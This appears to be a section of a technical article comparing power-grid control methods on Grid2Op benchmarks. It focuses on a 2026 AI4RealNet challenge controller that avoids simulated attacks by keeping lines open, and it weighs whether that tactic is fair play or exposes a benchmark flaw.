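The new controller survived 88% of the steps on the 36-substation grid but 22% on the 118-substation grid. Besides facing different attacks, the larger grid has more lines to protect and more variable generation. Running the same 118-substation weeks with the opponent switched off would show how much of the drop the attacks caused.

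A do-nothing controller would be another useful comparison. In Dorfer and colleagues' tests on the 2022 grid, one lasted for 19.2% of the steps, or about 387 per week. This isn't directly comparable with the new controller's 435 steps because the scenarios and attacks were different, but it raises the question of how much the new controller improved on doing nothing. The ranking of the controllers is also somewhat uncertain, because there were only five test weeks and no measure of the variation between them.

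### High scores without attacks

Zetto and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-style controller on the 14-substation grid. Their paper describes no opponent. The best version survived an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps, or 98.43%, compared with 91.80% for a strong PPO controller and 10.5% for doing nothing. These are averages of the peak results from four training runs, so a typical trained controller would probably do slightly worse.

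Zetto and colleagues conclude that this effectively solves the 14-substation benchmark, which is fair for the version without attacks. But on a grid of the same size, van der Sar and colleagues' controllers did well without attacks and failed early with them. Zetto and colleagues' controller might do much better under attack, since it can search several actions ahead, but we can't tell from its score without attacks.

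Testing without attacks could also lead a designer to choose the wrong controller. Zetto and colleagues compared a list of 203 topology actions with a shorter list of 82 selected using an N-1 check. The longer list gave faster and more stable learning, and they concluded that cutting the list too far was counterproductive. Under attack, the shorter list might do better. Van der Sar and colleagues found such a reversal when they restricted their controllers to robust substation arrangements.

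The most successful reward in Zetto and colleagues' experiments gives the controller 1 point for every step the grid keeps running and 0 if it fails. Without attacks, a grid with a line at 97% of its limit earns the same reward as one with plenty of spare capacity, as long as neither fails. If an opponent attacks during training, the same reward could teach the controller to keep some capacity free, because leaving too little would sometimes lead to a blackout.

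### How common is testing under attack?

The competitions have mostly moved away from attack-free rules, which van der Sar and colleagues call an "N-0" setting. The 2019 competition and the first 2020 competition had no attacker, but the 2020 robustness track and the 2021, 2022 and 2023 competitions did. The 2021 competition also asked controllers to raise an alarm when they needed human help.

Outside the competitions, only some studies test controllers against attacks, and the choice of grid makes a large difference. Studies on the 118-substation grid often include attacks because its competition version comes with an opponent. Lehna and colleagues, Hassouna and colleagues, and Dogoulis and Cordy all tested controllers this way. Attacks are less common on the 14-substation grid. Van der Sar and colleagues included them in their own experiments on that grid but mention none in their summaries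 of two other studies, from 2021 and 2022. One of those two studies reports that its controller completed 96.5% of week-long scenarios.

Results on the 36-substation grid are the easiest to misread because the grid has versions with and without attacks. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025), which combines language models with reinforcement learning, describes the 2020 robustness version, which has an opponent and 24 test weeks. Dogoulis and Cordy used a version without attacks. Survival results from two papers can therefore measure quite different abilities, even when both use a grid with the same 36 substations and 59 lines.

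## Avoiding attacks by keeping lines open: the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge

The 2026 competition again used attacks in three regions, but one of its top five controllers avoided almost all of them. Krame Kadurha and colleagues, who built it, report that the opponent cancels an attack if any line it could target in that region is already out of service. Their controller therefore disconnects one such line in each region in advance. In tests on 764 week-long scenarios, this cut the number of attacks by 97% but raised the share of completed scenarios by only 3.5 percentage points.

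### The challenge and its score

The competition was part of AI4REALNET, the EU project whose evaluation framework appeared earlier. The project's pre-event notice, *AI Competitions*, lists separate contests for power grids, railways and air traffic. Their aims include comparing methods and finding approaches that later systems could use. Bessa's *AINETUS*, a presentation on the project's software, lists the grid operators RTE and TenneT among the partners.

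The test grid is the 118-substation grid from the 2023 competition. The opponent can attack 22 of the grid's 186 lines, six in each of two regions and ten in the third. In each region, attacks are scheduled 32 hours apart on average and last about two hours. A week has about five scheduled attacks per region, or about 16 in total.

The score for a scenario has two parts, each on a scale from −100 to 100:

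score = 0.8 × operation + 0.2 × low carbon

The operation part depends on cost, and scores of −100 and 0 mean the same as in the 2020 competition. A controller scores 80 if its cost matches that of only reconnecting lines on a grid where overloads never cause disconnections. The low-carbon part rises with the share of available renewable energy that the controller uses. The four-to-one weighting is the same as in the 2023 totals, but this score has no assistant part, so controllers got no points for predicting their own failures.

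### A controller that simulates ten minutes ahead

The controller has no learned parts. It collects possible actions from several sources, simulates each one, and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. Each simulation applies the action once, then takes no further action for the rest of a ten-minute period. Control engineers call this method a rollout.

Many of the candidates come from a library of 907 substation arrangements that the team built in advance. Each had lowered the highest line loading in at least one simulated state where a line was above 85% of its limit. During operation, the controller also tries small rearrangements of substations near the overloaded lines. It considers opening as many as three lines, which means disconnecting them by opening their circuit breakers, and uses the line-outage factors described earlier to reject any opening that would push another line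 over its limit.

Changes in generation come from a set of fixed options and two optimisers. One optimiser is OptimCVXPY, an existing program from RTE, which calculates the grid's flows from scratch using the DC approximation. The team's own optimiser starts from the flows that the controller has just observed and uses the approximation only for the change:

predicted flow = observed flow + estimated effect of the new settings

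If a line carries 98 MW but the approximation gives 93 MW, OptimCVXPY starts with an error of 5 MW. The team's optimiser starts with the correct flow, so any error can come only from its estimate of how the flow will change. The team's optimiser aims to bring every line down to 95% of its limit and favours redispatch and batteries over cutting renewable output.

To compare actions, the controller gives each simulated state of the grid a cost:

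cost = 200 × sum of m × (ρ − 1)² over overloaded lines − sum of (1 − ρ)² over the other lines

The multiplier m rises from 1 to 4 as a line uses up its three-step overload allowance. A line at 110% of its limit adds 4 to the cost in its first overloaded step and 8 in its third. Reducing a line's load from 90% to 50% of its limit lowers the cost by only 0.24, so the controller prioritizes removing overloads. It takes the higher of the costs after five and ten minutes, then adds small penalties for unused renewable energy and, when the grid is uncongested, for redispatch.

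The controller also uses the rule that allows separate actions in each region. It starts with the best single action and adds the best action from each other region, one at a time, as long as the combination has a lower cost in simulation. This avoids the conflicts between regional actions described in the previous section.

A ten-minute simulation is too short to show a new moderate overload tripping a line. When a line is already overloaded, the controller therefore also simulates up to 40 minutes ahead and switches to another action if that would keep the grid running longer. It also checks for outages planned in the next hour. The simulations do not predict attacks, but the controller sometimes tests the loss of the most heavily loaded attackable line and adjusts generation if the result looks dangerous.

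### How an open line stops the attacks

The opponent draws a hidden schedule of attacks for each region at the start of the week. When an attack is due, the opponent cancels it if any attackable line in the region is already out of service. Otherwise, it picks a line, favouring heavily loaded ones, and the simulator checks the attack's duration and cost. Krame Kadurha and colleagues call an attack that passes these checks "realized".

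Cancelling one attack also cancels the rest of the schedule, because the countdown to the next attack does not restart and the opponent treats the next one as due at the following step. Suppose a region has five attacks scheduled, and the controller is holding a line open when the first comes due at hour 30. The opponent cancels that attack, then the other four over the next 20 minutes. The region then has no more attacks that week, even if the controller reconnects the line.

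In principle, the line has to be open only for those 20 minutes, but the controller cannot see the schedule that determines when they come. If it reconnected the line halfway through, the next attack would start immediately because it would already be due.

### A different rule in the published code

Grid2Op's published code for this type of opponent cancels an attack only if *every* attackable line in the region is out. Otherwise, the opponent attacks one of the lines still in service. An older version, 1.9.8, has the same condition, and the code that combines the regional opponents adds no other reason to cancel. The published code does confirm that the countdown does not restart after a cancelled attack.

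Under the published rule, opening one line in a region of six would leave five lines to attack. The controller would have faced most of its 16 scheduled attacks a week, or up to about 12,000 over 764 scenarios, but it faced 62. The environment used in the tests must therefore have behaved much as Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe, unless some other check was blocking the attacks. Their paper does not mention a modified opponent or explain the difference, so anyone repeating the experiment with the standard code could get a very different result.

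### Choosing and opening the lines

The team chose one line per region in advance to keep open, a practice they call "preventive withholding". They first excluded lines whose removal would split the grid or leave another attackable line as the only link between two parts of it. They then simulated disconnecting each remaining line in a range of grid states and averaged the highest loading from each state. In each region, they chose the line with the lowest average.

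The average can be low even when a few hours are dangerous. If opening a line leaves the highest loading at 70% nine times out of ten and at 130% the tenth time, the average is 76%. This method would rank that line above one whose opening always leaves the highest loading at 80%.

During operation, the controller follows these rules:

1. If no line on the grid is above 95% of its limit, disconnect any of the three chosen lines that are still in service and not in their cooldown period.
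2. Add the controller's ordinary action in the same step only if that action switches no lines and does not raise the simulated cost.
3. As long as no line is overloaded, do not reconnect an attackable line if it is the only one out in its region.

The first rule skips the simulation that the controller runs before almost every other action, so the controller can open a line even when doing so would overload another. A loading below 95% gives little protection. In the earlier example with three parallel lines, all three were at or below 80%, and losing A still overloaded B. The rule also does not check whether another attackable line in the region is already out, so the controller may open a second line after an attack has disconnected the first. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge the missing safety check and rely on their tests to measure its effect along with the rule's benefits.

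### Why the gain was small

The team ran the full controller on 764 scenarios, then repeated the runs with the opening of lines switched off. They also tested two simple controllers on the same scenarios:

| Controller | Realised attacks | Attacks per scenario | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 62 | 0.08 | 706 |
| Without opening lines | 2,378 | 3.1 | 679 |
| Do nothing | 1,226 | 1.6 | 152 |
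| Only reconnect lines | 3,513 | 4.6 | 92 |

The second version faced about three attacks a week instead of the 16 scheduled, because only the first two rules were turned off. The third rule still stopped it from reconnecting a region's only open line, so the first attack in a region usually left a line open, which prevented the rest. One attack in each of three regions over 764 scenarios would total 2,292 attacks, close to the 2,378 observed.

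This partly explains why the gain was small. After the first attack in each region, both versions usually had one attackable line out per region. The full controller avoided the sudden outage, and the team had chosen a line that was relatively harmless to lose, but the controller ran without that line from the start. The paper reports no test with all three rules off, which would have shown the full value of avoiding attacks.

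The controller also usually survived the attacks it did face. Despite 2,378 attacks, only 85 scenarios failed from any cause, so no improvement could have added more than 11 percentage points.

Opening lines in advance let the controller complete 60 of those 85 failed scenarios, but it failed 33 others that it had completed without opening lines, for a net gain of 27. Some of the new failures probably occurred because the grid has less capacity for rerouted power with three lines out. Others were probably due to chance, since removing a component with no clear overall effect changed the outcome of 59 scenarios.

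Krame Kadurha and colleagues compared the paired runs with McNemar's test, which considers only the scenarios whose outcome changed. If opening lines made no difference, the 93 changed outcomes would split about equally. A split at least as uneven as the observed 60 to 33 would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time (p = 0.007), so the gain is probably real.

The cancellation rule also explains why the controller that only reconnects lines did worse than the one that does nothing. Under the do-nothing controller, an attacked line stays out for the rest of the week, so the rule cancels any further attacks in its region. Reconnecting the line restores capacity but also lets the opponent attack again. The reconnecting controller faced nearly three times as many attacks and completed 60 fewer scenarios.

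### The other parts of the controller

The team removed each of eight other components in turn and ran the same 764 scenarios. The full controller completed 706.

| Component removed | Completed without it | Completed only with it | Completed only without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptimCVXPY | 631 | 89 | 14 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| Team's own optimiser | 682 | 43 | 19 | 0.003 |
| 40-minute check | 688 | 34 | 16 | 0.015 |
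| Preparation for planned outages | 689 | 23 | 6 | 0.002 |
| Small rearrangements near overloads | 689 | 42 | 25 | 0.050 |
| Keeping room to lower generation | 697 | 34 | 25 | 0.30 |
| Limits for planned outages in the team's optimiser | 700 | 11 | 5 | 0.21 |
| Opening lines to relieve overloads | 702 | 8 | 4 | 0.39 |

The largest difference came from OptimCVXPY, the optimiser that did worse than doing nothing when it ran alone.

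The preparation for planned outages acted in only 68 scenarios, but without it the controller lost 23 scenarios and gained 6. The preparation relies mostly on 246 recorded arrangements of a single substation that had survived the planned loss of one particular line. The team preferred these records to a forecast made at the time, because the arrangements with the lowest predicted loading just after the outage often failed later.

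Another component is meant to keep generators above their minimum output so that they can still reduce power. In scenarios that ended with an impossible redispatch, the generators together could typically reduce their output by only 79 MW in the next step, compared with 151 MW at the end of completed scenarios. Removing this component increased the number of impossible-redispatch failures from 7 to 13, but the change in the number of completed scenarios could be due to chance.

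The paired runs used the same attack schedules, but the attacks that took place could differ. A component that affects when lines are out also affects how many attacks the controller faces. Its effect in the table may therefore reflect both better control of the grid and a change in the number of attacks.

### The final test and the learned versions

In the competition's validation phase, the team tried 14 versions of the controller in 33 evaluations on 208 scenarios and used the results to decide which parts to keep. The submitted version completed 184 of those scenarios and scored 72.93. On a separate final set, it completed 189 of 208 (91%) and scored 64.39. Krame Kadurha and colleagues have not found out why the score fell while completions rose. The score also depends on operating costs and on how early failures happen, so it can fall even when the controller completes more scenarios.

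Opening lines would account for about seven of the 189 completions in the final test if it helped as much there as in the 764 local scenarios. The team did not report a final test without line opening.

The choice of lines to open was hard to improve. The competition let controllers adjust to new data before testing, and the team used this step to compare its original three lines with three alternatives on ten scenarios, which were too few for a reliable choice. In the validation phase, the alternatives led by 16.5 points and replaced the originals, but the score on the 208 scenarios rose by only 0.78, a difference well within what chance could produce. In the final phase, the alternatives trailed by 4.2 points, so the original lines stayed.

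The controller used 17,384 seconds of computing time on the 208 validation scenarios, or about 84 seconds per simulated week, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds. The other four leading entries took between 6,744 and 57,763 seconds. Only one of them had a better ratio of score to computing time, and its score was lower. Neither the organisers nor the other leading teams appear to have published an account of the results, so it is unclear whether anyone else used the cancellation rule.

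The team also tried adding learned components to earlier versions of the controller. A network that proposed extra actions did not detectably improve the score. The best learned method for ranking actions only matched the formula above. A network that chose actions directly, without comparing them in simulation, did worse after training than before.

Some of the ranking methods were meant to predict which actions would help the grid survive a line loss 40 to 200 steps later. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, they ranked the first higher only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Krame Kadurha and colleagues limit this conclusion to the models and data they tried. They could also have missed a small benefit, because the outcome of a scenario changes easily.

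### Fair play, or a flaw in the benchmark?

Keeping lines open to avoid attacks seems a legitimate way to win points. The challenge allowed controllers to disconnect lines, and switching lines is an ordinary tool for real operators. Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe the rule they exploited and report how much exploiting it helped. Most of their controller's success didn't depend on this tactic, since the controller completed 679 of the 764 local scenarios without opening lines in advance.

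The benchmark is still flawed as a test of robustness. Grid2Op's developers limit the opponent to keep the task fair, but this limit lets a controller prevent attacks by keeping lines open. A real storm can hit a region even when one of its lines is already out. The full controller faced about one attack every 12 weeks, so its high completion rate is weak evidence of how well it handles sudden outages. The runs without deliberate opening are better evidence, although they usually include only one attack per region.

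The rule can also distort comparisons between controllers whose designers don't know about it. Most earlier L2RPN controllers reconnect lines as soon as they can, which is usually sensible but leads to more attacks in this challenge. Reporting the number of attacks that took place alongside the score would show the difference but not correct for it. Using the rule in Grid2Op's published code instead would remove most of the advantage of keeping lines open, because the opponent would attack another line.

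Krame Kadurha and colleagues warn that an attacker able to target another line could exploit the backup capacity lost through withholding. In the earlier example with four parallel lines, the grid could safely lose one line but not two. If the controller held one open, an attack on any of the other three would overload the remaining two.
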